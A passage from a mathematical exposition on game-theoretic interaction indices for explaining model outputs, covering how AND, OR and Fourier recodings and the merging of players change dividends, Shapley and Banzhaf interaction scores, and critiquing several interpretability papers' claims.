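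Pair scores can be positive even when there is no pairwise interaction. The three-player AND has value only when all three players are present, so its only nonzero dividend belongs to the triple. Yet under a cap of 2, every index in the table gives every pair a positive score. These scores come entirely from the three-way interaction, which the cap excludes from the explanation.

The same thing happens in the sentiment game with "not", "very" and "good". The dividend of "not" and "very" is 0, and the dividend of all three words is −1. Under a cap of 2, Shapley-Taylor scores the pair −1/3, and the other three indices score it −1/2. A reader of the list would conclude that "not" and "very" interact, but they interact only when "good" is present.

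Scores from real models are ambiguous in the same way. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap with a cap of 2 to a BERT language model that judged film reviews. In the review "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" received 0.818, while each of the two words had a negative score. The pair's score plausibly reflects an interaction between the two words, since they reverse each other's meaning. But it could also include dividends of larger sets, such as the two words together with "movie", and these can't be separated using the list of scores alone. Calculating the pair's own dividend would separate them, and takes only four evaluations of the model.

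## Recoding the same players: AND, OR and parity

The indices above are all weighted sums of dividends, and each dividend is the weight of an AND. An analyst can also describe a game with other functions of the same players, such as OR or parity. The players and the value function stay the same, but the list of interactions can be very different.

To compare such descriptions, let $z_i$ be 1 when player $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent. The pure AND game of a set $S$ is then the product of its members' variables, and the inversion formula becomes a polynomial:

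$$v(z) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} a(S) \prod_{i \in S} z_i.$$

The dividends are the coefficients of this polynomial, and the top order of the game is its degree.

### One OR, thirty-one dividends

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative. This is an OR interaction, an effect that needs at least one member of a set. Suppose the score falls by 2 when one or both of the words are present. The dividends are then −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. The pair's dividend is positive because it corrects for counting the same effect twice, not because the two words together are praise.

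With more players, the corrections multiply. The OR of five players is 1 unless all five are absent, so

$$v = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5} (1 - z_i).$$

Multiplying out gives $a(S) = (-1)^{|S|-1}$ for every nonempty set, so all 31 dividends are nonzero and their signs alternate with the size of the set. A reader who saw only the dividends would find interactions of every order, even though the game's rule requires only that at least one player be present.

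Li and Zhang therefore define a separate score for OR interactions. For a nonempty set it is

$$b(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L),$$

and $b(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$. Apart from the sign in front, this is the dividend formula with the present and absent states swapped. The value of a coalition $T$ is $b(\emptyset)$ plus the scores of all the sets that share at least one player with $T$. For the OR of five players, the full set scores 1 and every other set scores 0. The AND of five players, on the other hand, has 31 nonzero OR scores, so neither description is shorter in general.

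### Parity

The parity of $t$ players is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, write it as

$$p_t = \tfrac12\Bigl[1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-2z_i)\Bigr].$$

In the expansion, every nonempty set of size $s$ has the dividend $(-2)^{s-1}$. For five players, the dividends are:

| Size of the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
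|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Dividend in the OR game | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dividend in the parity game | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 |

The parity game takes only the values 0 and 1, but the dividend of the full set is 16. The dividends sum to $5 - 20 + 40 - 40 + 16 = 1$, the value of the full set.

Parity has a short description in the Fourier basis, also called the Walsh basis. For each set $S$ of players, this basis contains a function $\chi_S$, which is $+1$ when an even number of the players in $S$ are present and $-1$ when an odd number are. Every game is a weighted sum of these functions, with weights $F(S)$. The parity of all five players is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \chi_N$, so its only nonzero weights are $F(\emptyset) = \tfrac12$ and $F(N) = -\tfrac12$.

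Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this basis to explain language models on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. Their method fits a small number of Fourier coefficients to the model's scores on masked inputs, and then converts them to whichever index the analyst wants. The dividends are

$$a(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T),$$

and the Banzhaf interaction index is $(-2)^{|S|}F(S)$. Each Banzhaf score is thus one rescaled Fourier coefficient. In the five-player parity game, the full set has a Banzhaf score of 16 and all smaller sets score 0. Under an order cap of 2, the Banzhaf index would report nothing, although every player can change the outcome in every context.

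The three games need the following numbers of nonzero terms in each description, leaving out the constant:

| Game on five players | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| OR | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| Parity | 31 | 31 | 1 |

Swapping the present and absent states turns ANDs into ORs but changes only the signs of the Fourier coefficients. An AND and an OR of the same players therefore take equally many terms in the Fourier basis, and both take a large number.

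### Recoding preserves the top order

All three descriptions of these games have top order 5 because they are related by affine recodings, which replace each $z_i$ with a new variable $y_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i z_i$, where $\beta_i \neq 0$. OR scores are, up to sign, the coefficients of a polynomial in $1 - z_i$, and Fourier coefficients are those of a polynomial in $1 - 2z_i$. Any rule that assigns two different numbers to a player's two states is an affine recoding, because two points determine a line.

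To rewrite a game in the new variables, substitute $z_i = (y_i - \alpha_i)/\beta_i$ into each product:

$$\prod_{i \in S} z_i = \prod_{i \in S} \frac{y_i - \alpha_i}{\beta_i}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives only products of $y_i$ over $S$ and its subsets, so the degree can't rise. The same argument applies to the change back from $y$ to $z$, so the degree can't fall either, and the top order stays the same.

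Recoding also preserves the largest interacting sets. Suppose that $M$ has a nonzero dividend and no larger set containing $M$ does. Then the product of the $y_i$ over $M$ can come only from the product of the $z_i$ over $M$, so it has the nonzero coefficient $a(M)/\prod_{i \in M}\beta_i$. The coefficient of a smaller set can become zero, because the sets containing it also contribute to it.

Recoding turns a product of $d$ variables into at most $2^d$ terms, so a game with $m$ nonzero terms and top order $d$ has at most $m\,2^d$ terms after any recoding. If the game contains only single players and pairs, the number of terms grows at most fourfold, and the choice of description makes little difference. For a game of order 10, the factor can be 1,024.

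Recoding also explains the coin that distinguished the interaction indices. In the variables $z_i - x$, the coefficient of a set $R$ is

$$\sum_{S \supseteq R} a(S)\, x^{|S|-|R|},$$

which is the average joint effect of $R$ when each other player is present with probability $x$. The indices differ in how they choose $x$, so much of their disagreement about low-order effects comes from where the analyst places the zero of each player's variable.

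### The condition "in the same variables"

Rommens and colleagues proved a more general result in September 2026. They study networks in which each node updates its state based on the states of other nodes, and address a dispute over whether such systems need groups of nodes or only pairs. They define the interaction order of an update rule as the smallest $d$ for which the rule is a sum of functions of at most $d$ variables each. These functions can be ANDs, ORs, parities, thresholds or anything else. For on/off variables, they show that the interaction order equals the degree of the rule's polynomial, so it is the top order of the corresponding game.

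The proof uses the joint effect of a set $A$, the alternating sum that also defines the dividend. If a function does not depend on one member of $A$, switching that member on or off does not change the function's value, so the joint effect of $A$ in that function is 0. If a rule is a sum of functions of at most $d$ variables each and $A$ has more than $d$ members, each function does not depend on at least one member of $A$, so the joint effect of $A$ is also 0 for the rule. A rule with a nonzero dividend of order 5 therefore cannot be written exactly as a sum of functions of fewer than 5 variables each, and any two exact representations of a rule "in the same node variables" have the same interaction order.

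One of their examples shows how little this fixes below the top. A node has three neighbours and switches on when at least two of them are on. Its rule is

$$z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_3 + z_2 z_3 - 2 z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

The rule refers only to pairs, and the three-way term appears because the pairs are joined by "or". The AND of the same three neighbours has a single interaction. When the on and off states of every neighbour are swapped, both rules have interactions on all three pairs and the triple. An analyst who listed only the interacting sets could therefore tell the two rules apart in the original coding but not in the swapped one.

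The condition about variables is essential. Rommens and colleagues consider the parity of two inputs, which is 1 for the states (1,0) and (0,1) and 0 otherwise. The number $w = z_1 + 2z_2$ takes a different value in each of the four states, so parity is also a function of $w$ alone, equal to 1 when $w$ is 1 or 2. A function of one variable has no interactions, but this one still depends on both inputs through $w$. In the original variables, no sum of a function of $z_1$ and a function of $z_2$ equals parity. Any such sum satisfies $v(0,0) + v(1,1) = v(1,0) + v(0,1)$, which for parity would mean $0 = 2$.

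The theorem therefore does not cover changes the analyst makes to the players, such as combining words into a phrase or using rotated directions instead of neurons.

Order also doesn't measure how complicated a model's rule is, and a long list of dividends doesn't mean that the rule is complicated. Rommens and colleagues point out that parity has the highest possible order but a very short definition for any number of inputs. A weighted sum with random weights has order 1, but describing it requires listing every weight.

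### Thresholds and noise

The invariance of the top order concerns coefficients that are exactly zero. In practice, analysts discard small coefficients, and what counts as small depends on the coding. Take ten players and the game

$$v = z_1 + z_1 z_2 \cdots z_{10}.$$

A ten-player game whose only nonzero dividends are 1 for player 1 alone and 1 for all ten players together has top order 10. In the Fourier basis, the coefficient of player 1 is $-513/1024$, and every other coefficient except the constant is $\pm 1/1024$. If the analyst discards everything below 5% of the largest coefficient in each basis, the order-10 interaction remains among the dividends, but only the constant and the coefficient of player 1 remain in the Fourier basis.

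Both results are reasonable answers to different questions. The ten-player AND affects only one of 1,024 coalitions, so it hardly matters for predicting the score of a random coalition, but it makes up half of the score when all the players are present. Anyone who claims that a model's interactions are of low order should therefore state the coding as well as the threshold.

Noise also affects the codings differently. A dividend of a set of size $s$ adds and subtracts $2^s$ scores. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each score has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the dividend has noise of variance $2^s\sigma^2$. A Fourier coefficient averages all $2^n$ scores, so its noise has variance $\sigma^2/2^n$ for every set. Kang and colleagues choose the Fourier basis partly for this reason, and report that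 an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice because it amplified noise.

The advantage is largest for small sets. With ten players, the noise in a pair's dividend has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, compared with $\sigma/8$ for its Banzhaf score. There is no advantage for the full set, because its dividend and its Fourier coefficient differ only by a constant factor.

### Splitting a score into ANDs and ORs

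Li and Zhang believe that a network's output mixes AND and OR effects. A list that allows both could then be shorter than a list of either kind. Their method, which Chen and colleagues also use, starts by measuring $v(T)$ for all $2^n$ coalitions. It then splits each score into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T.$$

The number $\gamma_T$ is free and can differ for every coalition. The dividend formula, applied to $v_{\text{and}}$, gives the AND interactions $I_{\text{and}}(S)$. The formula for $b(S)$, applied to $v_{\text{or}}$, gives the OR interactions $I_{\text{or}}(S)$. Finally, an optimiser chooses all the $\gamma_T$ together to minimise the total absolute strength of the interactions:

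$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{S \subseteq N} \bigl( |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)| \bigr).$$

This is the penalty that statisticians use in the LASSO, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to zero.

For "boring" and "disappointing", with a score of −2 whenever at least one of them is present, three possible splits give:

| Choice of $\gamma_T$ | AND terms for each word | AND term for the pair | OR term for the pair | Total strength |
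|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 v(T)$ | −2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| $-\tfrac12 v(T)$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The top row keeps everything in the AND part, which gives the ordinary dividends. The penalty is lower for the bottom row, which matches how a person would describe the sentence.

Li and Zhang also let the optimiser change each score by up to 5% of the difference between $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ to make the list shorter. This tolerance can remove an effect with a large dividend. Suppose the score contains a five-player parity effect worth 10% of that difference. Its largest dividend is 16 times as big, or 160% of the difference. But the effect moves each score only 5% of the difference above or below its midpoint, so the tolerance can remove all of it except a constant.

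### An exact match for every split

Chen and colleagues prove that the AND and OR terms together reproduce the model's score on every masked version of the input, a property they call universal matching. The proof applies the inversion formula to each part separately. The AND terms add up to $v_{\text{and}}(T)$ and the OR terms to $v_{\text{or}}(T)$, and the $\gamma_T$ cancel in the sum. The match is therefore exact for any $\gamma$, including random numbers, as long as the analyst keeps all the terms and allows no error in the scores. Chen and colleagues point this out and add that the match also holds when the optimiser stops short of the best solution.

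An exact match on all $2^n$ masked inputs sounds like strong confirmation, but it gives no reason to prefer one list over another. There are $2^{n+1}$ terms to describe $2^n$ scores, so infinitely many lists fit perfectly. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five on/off variables:

$$z_1z_2z_3 + z_2z_3 + z_3z_4 + (z_4 \lor z_5),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". It has a description with three AND terms and one OR term. Replacing $z_4 \lor z_5$ with $z_4 + z_5 - z_4z_5$ gives another description with six AND terms. Both are exact.

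The penalty picks the shorter list here, but it doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose that the words "funny" and "clever" each add 1 to the score, whatever else is present. This is a game without any interaction. For two on/off variables, however,

$$z_1 + z_2 = z_1 z_2 + (z_1 \lor z_2).$$

The left-hand side lists two individual effects, and the right-hand side lists only an AND interaction and an OR interaction. Both lists have two terms and a total strength of 2. No list can have a smaller total, because the score rises by 2 from the empty to the full coalition and no term can add more than its own strength to that rise. Both lists therefore get the same penalty, even though only one contains interactions.

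This doesn't contradict the theorem about interaction order. The game has order 1 because single-player terms are enough to describe it. In the AND-OR list, the two-player parts of the AND and the OR cancel. A list that uses both kinds of term can therefore overstate a game's order, but it can't understate the order if it matches the game exactly.

Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real model. They took one sentence from a film-review dataset and a BERT language model trained to judge sentiment, and ran the optimiser from two different starting values of $\gamma$. The two runs had only 21% of their 100 strongest interactions in common.

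Li and Zhang attribute the difference to local minima with similar penalties. But the penalty is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in $\gamma$, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global one. Either the two lists are tied, like the two descriptions of "funny" and "clever", or the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. If they are tied, a better optimiser won't help. Li and Zhang usually start from $\gamma = 0$, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't give a reason to prefer it.

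### Choosing a list that transfers

Chen and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not enough, and also require interactions to transfer between models trained for the same task. Their revised method explains several models at once. For each set of players, it mainly penalises the strongest interaction found in any of the models. If one model has a strong interaction for a set, the others can have it too with little added penalty. A smaller penalty on all interactions keeps the lists short. The models also share most of their $\gamma$ values, because the method limits how far each model can depart from a common split.

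Chen and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of models: two sizes of BERT, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers that recognise the digit 3. The models in each pair shared more of their strongest interactions than they did under the original penalty, though the lists of interactions became slightly less sparse. Chen and colleagues suggest that different networks may converge on a set of "ultimate interactions" for a task.

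The higher overlap is weak evidence for that suggestion, because the method chooses the splits to make the lists agree, and Chen and colleagues measured the agreement on the same pairs of models. A stricter test would choose the common split using some models and then apply it unchanged to a different one. Plain dividends would also give a fair comparison, since they have no free parameters.

The models shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. This may reflect what the models learned, but noise would produce the same pattern. The variance of the noise doubles with each additional player, so even if two models had learned the same six-player interaction, it would be harder to detect in both than a shared two-player interaction.

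### Are the terms concepts?

Li and Zhang call each strong interaction a symbolic concept encoded by the network, because a small number of them explains the output on every masked input. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, give four reasons for trusting such explanations: the explanations are sparse, they match the output on all masked inputs, the same interactions recur in different inputs, and a recurring interaction tends to favour the same class each time. The paper claims only that the network as a whole behaves as if it used these interactions, and acknowledges that it need not have a neuron for any of them.

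Ren and colleagues also criticise older methods that approximate a network with a simpler model, because a good match can't guarantee that the two "use exactly the same inference patterns". The same criticism applies to their own list of ANDs and ORs, which is also a simpler model. Since the list matches the network for every split between ANDs and ORs, the evidence that the network uses these patterns has to come from their sparsity and recurrence.

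The optimiser chooses the split to make the list look sparse. Plain dividends are one of the available splits, so the AND-OR list can never have a greater total strength than the list of dividends, and its smaller total is not evidence about the network. But if the $2^n$ scores were random numbers, an exact list would almost certainly need $2^n$ nonzero terms under any split. When a few dozen terms closely reproduce thousands of scores, the scores must have some structure. Running the same procedure on shuffled scores could show how much of the apparent sparsity comes from the penalty and the threshold.

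Ren et al. and Chen et al. both extend the proven sparsity of AND interactions to OR interactions by swapping the present and absent states. This doesn't follow, because the five-player AND has one AND term but 31 OR terms. The sparsity theorem also assumes that the model's average confidence falls as more of the input is masked. After the swap, average confidence rises instead, so the assumption would need separate justification.

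Recurrence across inputs is better evidence, because the original penalty handles one input at a time and can't make the lists for different inputs agree. If "boring" and "disappointing" produce the same OR term in hundreds of reviews, the model probably responds to the two words consistently. But if the scores for the two words follow the same pattern in every review, their AND terms and Fourier coefficients recur too, so recurrence can't show that the relation between the words is an OR.

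## Merging players into groups

Merging combines several players into one, so that they are always present or absent together. For example, the pieces "rain" and "ing" can be merged into the word "raining". Merging shortens the list of players, whereas recoding keeps the list and changes how the analyst describes the game. The dividends of the merged game follow from the original ones by a simple rule.

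### The merging rule

An analyst can divide the $n$ players into $m$ non-overlapping groups, some of which may contain only one player. The merged game $w$ has these groups as its players, and the value of a set $C$ of groups is the value of all their members together in the original game. Gevaert and Saeys call this the reduced game and give an example. Player 1 adds 1 to every coalition it joins, and players 2 and 3 have values of 2 and 4 alone and 7 together. After players 2 and 3 merge, the two remaining players have values of 1 and 7 alone and 8 together. The dividend of 1 that players 2 and 3 had as a pair is now part of the merged player's individual value.

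For the general case, let $\tau(T)$ be the set of groups in which $T$ has at least one member, or in other words the groups that $T$ touches. The value of $C$ is the sum of the old dividends of all sets that lie inside its groups, and a set lies inside them exactly when every group it touches belongs to $C$. Hence

$$w(C) = \sum_{T:\ \tau(T) \subseteq C} a(T) = \sum_{D \subseteq C}\Bigl(\,\sum_{T:\ \tau(T) = D} a(T)\Bigr).$$

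The right-hand side assigns one number to each set $D$ of groups and adds up the numbers for all $D$ inside $C$. Only the dividends of $w$ have this property, so the number in brackets is the dividend of $D$:

$$a_w(D) = \sum_{T:\ \tau(T) = D} a(T).$$

The dividend of a set of groups is the sum of the original dividends of all player sets that contain at least one member of each of those groups and no members of other groups. The polynomial form of the game leads to the same rule. Merging replaces the variables $z_i$ of a group's members with a single variable $y$, and $y^2 = y$ because $y$ is 0 or 1. A product that contains the variables of several members of a group therefore reduces to one with a single factor for that group.

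The sentiment game with "not", "very" and "good" has dividends of −1 for "not", 3 for "good", −5 for "not" and "good", 2 for "very" and "good", and −1 for all three words. Merging two of the words gives:

| Merged words | Merged player alone | Other word alone | Both together | Nonzero dividends | Total absolute strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | 5 of 8 | 12 |
| very, good | 5 | −1 | −6 | 3 of 4 | 12 |
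| not, very | −1 | 3 | −4 | 3 of 4 | 8 |
| not, good | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 |

When "not" and "very" merge, their effects on "good" partly cancel, and the new player's interaction with "good" is $-5 + 2 - 1 = -4$. When "not" and "good" merge, the largest interaction in the game is no longer listed as an interaction. It becomes part of the merged phrase's own score, $-1 + 3 - 5 = -3$. The dividends in each row still add up to −2, the score of the full phrase.

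### What merging can and cannot increase

Merging cannot raise the top order, because a set of $t$ players touches at most $t$ groups. The merged game's dividend for a set of groups is the sum of the old dividends of the player sets that touch exactly those groups, and each player set contributes to only one such sum. A sum can be nonzero only if at least one of its terms is, so merging cannot raise the number of nonzero dividends. It cannot raise the total absolute strength either, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values.

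Merging players can raise the density, because it can reduce the number of possible sets much more than the number of nonzero dividends. Take a game with ten players and 20 nonzero dividends among its 1,024 sets, a density of about 2%. Merging the players into five pairs leaves 32 possible sets. If each of the 20 original sets touches a different combination of pairs, there are still 20 nonzero dividends, and the density is 62.5%. The model and its scores are the same in both cases. A density of 2% with word pieces in one study and 60% with phrases in another therefore does not show that the first study's model is sparser.

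The guarantee about the number of dividends holds when every nonzero dividend is counted. In practice analysts count only the dividends above a threshold, and merging can raise that count by combining many weak interactions between words into one strong interaction between phrases. Suppose two phrases of three words each interact only through the nine pairs that take one word from each phrase, and every pair has a dividend of 0.04. All nine dividends are below a threshold of 0.1. If the analyst merges each phrase into one player, the nine dividends add up to a single dividend of 0.36, which is above the threshold.

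### Effects that merging hides

Merging players can completely hide some of their effects. Suppose a model scores how likely a text is to contain a punctuation error, and its score rises by 1 when exactly one of an opening and a closing quotation mark is present. This is the exclusive-or of two players, with dividends of 1 for each mark and −2 for the pair. If the analyst merges the two marks into one player, its dividend is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. The merged player has no effect on the score, although adding either mark alone changes the score whether or not the other is present.

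A merged game keeps only the coalitions that contain each group as a whole or leave it out entirely. Five pairs made from ten players keep 32 of the 1,024 coalitions, and any effect confined to the other 992 is lost. In the five-player parity game, merging two players leaves a group that has no effect, since adding two players at once never changes whether the number present is odd. The game reduces to the parity of the other three players. The top order falls from 5 to 3, the number of nonzero dividends from 31 to 7 and their total absolute strength from 121 to 13. An AND or an OR of five players changes less, because merging two of them produces an AND or an OR of four.

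Merging a group into one player loses no information when every set with a nonzero dividend contains either all of the group or none of it. Such a group is a partnership, the kind of set Fujimoto and colleagues base their axioms on. The members of a partnership do not change the value of any set of other players until all of them are present. This rules out a nonzero dividend for any set containing only part of the group, because in a smallest such set, adding that part to the other players would change their value.

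For a partnership, the merged game has the same dividends as the original, attached to smaller sets, so turning the idiom in the rain sentence into one player loses no information. If the model also responded to "raining" by itself, the merged game would add that response to the idiom's score, and the analyst could no longer separate the word's effect from the idiom's.

### Scores between players outside the group

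Merging players can change most interaction indices, even for sets of players outside the group. These indices average the joint effect of a set over contexts made up of other players, and merging changes which contexts exist and how much weight each one has. Dividends don't depend on these contexts, so a set made up only of players that stay single keeps its dividend.

The table shows how much merging changes the interaction scores in a pure AND game of four players. Players 3 and 4 are merged first, which leaves players 1 and 2 separate. Reducing the game to two players means merging the combined player with either 1 or 2, so the last column gives the score between player 1 and a single player made of 2, 3 and 4.

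| Score of the pair | Players 1, 2, 3, 4 | Players 1, 2, [34] | Players 1, [234] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, cap 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, cap 2 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 1 |

Players 1 and 2 interact only when players 3 and 4 are both present. In the Banzhaf index, players 3 and 4 are each present independently with probability 1/2, so both are present with probability 1/4. After 3 and 4 merge, they are always present or absent together, so both are present with probability 1/2. The other indices change for the same reason, though they use different probabilities.

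In the rain sentence, how an analyst splits "raining" affects the score of "cats" and "dogs". If "rain" and "ing" are separate players, the idiom is an AND of five, and "cats" and "dogs" have a Banzhaf score of 0.25 and a Shapley interaction score of 0.5. If "raining" is one player, these scores rise to 0.5 and 0.67. Two language models that split the word differently would therefore get different scores for "cats" and "dogs", even if they responded identically to every masked version of the sentence.

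The dividends determine when such a change happens. In each of these indices, the weight of a dividend $a(T)$ in a pair's score depends only on the size of $T$, once the analyst has fixed the cap. Merging two players $k$ and $l$ changes the size of $T$ only if $T$ contains both of them. A pair $\{i,j\}$ that stays outside the merger is therefore affected only by sets that contain $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$. Its Shapley interaction score changes by

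$$\sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j,k,l\}} \frac{a(T)}{(|T|-1)(|T|-2)}.$$

Merging players into a group never changes the pair scores of players outside the group if the game has top order 3 or less. In a game of higher order, merging can change these scores and even their sign. For example, if a game is the four-player AND plus a dividend of −0.4 for players 1 and 2, the Shapley interaction score of that pair is $-0.4 + \tfrac13 \approx -0.07$. Merging players 3 and 4 raises it to $-0.4 + \tfrac12 = 0.1$.

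### Axioms about merging

Merging players changes the scores, so game theorists have asked which changes a good index should allow. The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two players merge, the merged player's value equals the sum of their earlier values. Gevaert and Saeys report that it is the only value that does so among those that average a player's contributions with weights depending only on the size of the context.

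The proof uses dividends. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a set $T$ of $t$ players the share $a(T)/2^{t-1}$, so two members together receive $2a(T)/2^{t-1} = a(T)/2^{t-2}$. After they merge, the set has $t-1$ players, and the merged player receives the same amount, $a(T)/2^{t-2}$. If $T$ contains only one of the two players, its size and the shares stay the same.

The 2-efficiency condition does not extend to groups of three. In a four-player AND, each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so three players have 3/8 between them. If they merge, the game becomes a two-player AND, and the merged player has a value of 1/2. Merging the three players in two steps satisfies 2-efficiency at each step, but the first merger changes the third player's value. When players 1 and 2 merge, the new player gets $\tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac14$, and player 3's value rises from 1/8 to 1/4 because the game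 is now a three-player AND. The second merger therefore gives $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$.

Tsai and colleagues use a version of 2-efficiency for interaction scores, which requires the score of player 1 with the merged player [34] to equal the sum of player 1's scores with player 3 and with player 4. In the four-player AND, the Banzhaf interaction index meets this condition, since $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, but the Shapley interaction index does not, since $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13$ is more than 1/2. Tsai and colleagues prove that for three or more players, Faith-Banzhaf is the only index defined by a weighted fit that satisfies 2-efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Replacing 2-efficiency with interaction efficiency gives Faith-Shap. An analyst choosing between these two indices is therefore deciding whether scores should add up across a merger of two players or add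 up to the full payoff.

The Shapley interaction index has its own connection with merging, because its pair score can be defined by means of a merged player. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, write it as

$$I(i,j) = \phi_{[ij]} - \phi_i^{\,N \setminus \{j\}} - \phi_j^{\,N \setminus \{i\}}.$$

The first term is the Shapley value of the merged player. The other two are the Shapley values of $i$ in the game without $j$ and of $j$ in the game without $i$. In the first term, a set $T$ that contains both players contributes $a(T)/(|T|-1)$, because the merger reduces its size by one. Sets that contain only one of the two contribute the same amount to the first term as to one of the others, so they cancel. The remaining contributions add up to the Shapley interaction score of the pair. In the three-player AND, the merged player has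 value 1/2 and each of the two players has value 0 without the other, so the score is 1/2.

Sumiyasu and colleagues use this idea to find small groups of patches from which a classifier can recognise an image. Their method, MoXI, starts with the patch that raises the classifier's confidence most by itself. At each later step, it treats the patches chosen so far as one player and adds the patch whose individual effect plus interaction with that player is largest. All other patches stay masked, so this interaction is a dividend of the merged game, and by the merging rule it includes every interaction between the new patch and any part of the group. MoXI can skip a patch with a large individual effect because it repeats information already in the group.

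Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on ImageNet images that the classifier had recognised correctly. With only 4% of the patches visible, the classifier's accuracy reached 90% when MoXI chose the patches and 25% when they were chosen by Shapley value. A large lead was to be expected, because the sum that MoXI maximises equals the rise in confidence from adding a patch, which is very close to what the test measures. The result still shows how poorly individually important patches can work as a group.

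Reduced partnership consistency, a condition from Fujimoto and colleagues, requires a partnership's interaction score to equal its value as a merged player. In Gevaert and Saeys's version, a second axiom applies when a partnership adds the same amount to every coalition. It requires the partnership's score to be that amount and any set that combines the partnership with other players to score zero. With linearity and symmetry, the two axioms leave only the Shapley interaction index if single players' scores must satisfy efficiency, and only the Banzhaf interaction index if they must satisfy 2-efficiency.

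Players 1 and 2 form a partnership in the four-player AND, and merging them gives an AND of three players. The merged player has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4, which match the pair's scores under the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. Shapley-Taylor gives the pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives it 3/10, so neither meets the condition. For a phrase whose words do nothing separately, the Shapley interaction score is therefore the phrase's Shapley value as a single player.

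For any other group, the two numbers differ. The Shapley value of the merged player is

$$\phi_{[S]} = I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \cap S \neq S} \frac{a(T)}{|T \setminus S| + 1}.$$

The sum covers the interactions that involve only part of the group, including the individual effects of its members. Such interactions are common in trained models, so an interaction score is generally a poor estimate of what a phrase contributes as a unit.

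### When a group's value differs from the sum of its members' values

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) observe in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that no theory determines whether an analyst should use words or tokens, or pixels or regions, as players. They say that attributions conflict when a group's value as a single player differs from the sum of its members' values as separate players, and they look for the cause.

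The merging rule gives an exact answer for the Shapley value. Suppose a set $T$ contains $k$ members of the group, with $k \geq 1$, and $r$ players outside it. Before the merger, the $k$ members together receive $k/(k+r)$ of the dividend $a(T)$. Afterwards the merged player is one of $r+1$ players and receives $1/(r+1)$. The difference is

$$\frac{k}{k+r} - \frac{1}{r+1} = \frac{r(k-1)}{(k+r)(r+1)}.$$

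It is zero if $r = 0$ or $k = 1$, so a conflict comes only from interactions between at least two members of the group and at least one player outside it.

Zheng and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they replace the merged player's value with a new quantity. They define the attribution of a group $S$ as

$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr],$$

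where $I_{\text{and}}$ and $I_{\text{or}}$ are the AND and OR interactions from Li and Zhang's method. They prove that the members' Shapley values sum to $\varphi(S)$ plus the members' shares of all interactions that contain only part of the group. From this they conclude that partial overlaps cause the conflict.

The algebra is correct, but $\varphi(S)$ is not the value of the group as a single player. For the group of players 1 and 2, the three quantities are:

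| Game | Sum of members' Shapley values | Shapley value of merged player | $\varphi(\{1,2\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone earns 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AND of 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

By the original definition, only the last game has a conflict, and its single interaction contains the whole group. The two games in which $\varphi$ differs from the members' sum have none. A partial overlap with a group of two includes only one member, so it can never cause a conflict. With a larger group, a partial overlap can cause one if it includes two or more members and an outsider.

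Zheng and colleagues' example has the same problem. It has four players, with interactions among {1,2,3,4}, {1,2} and {2,3,4}, and the group is again {1,2}. Their theorem attributes the conflict to {2,3,4}. But the group receives a third of that interaction both before the merger, through player 2, and after it. The group's share changes only for the interaction among all four players, where it falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

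Their example of "rain" and "-ing" in the idiom "raining cats and dogs" shows the same discrepancy. The formula for $\varphi$ assigns the two pieces 2/5 of the idiom's effect, the sum of their separate shares. With words as players, the Shapley value of "raining" is 1/4 of the effect. The two values differ even though the only interaction contains both pieces.

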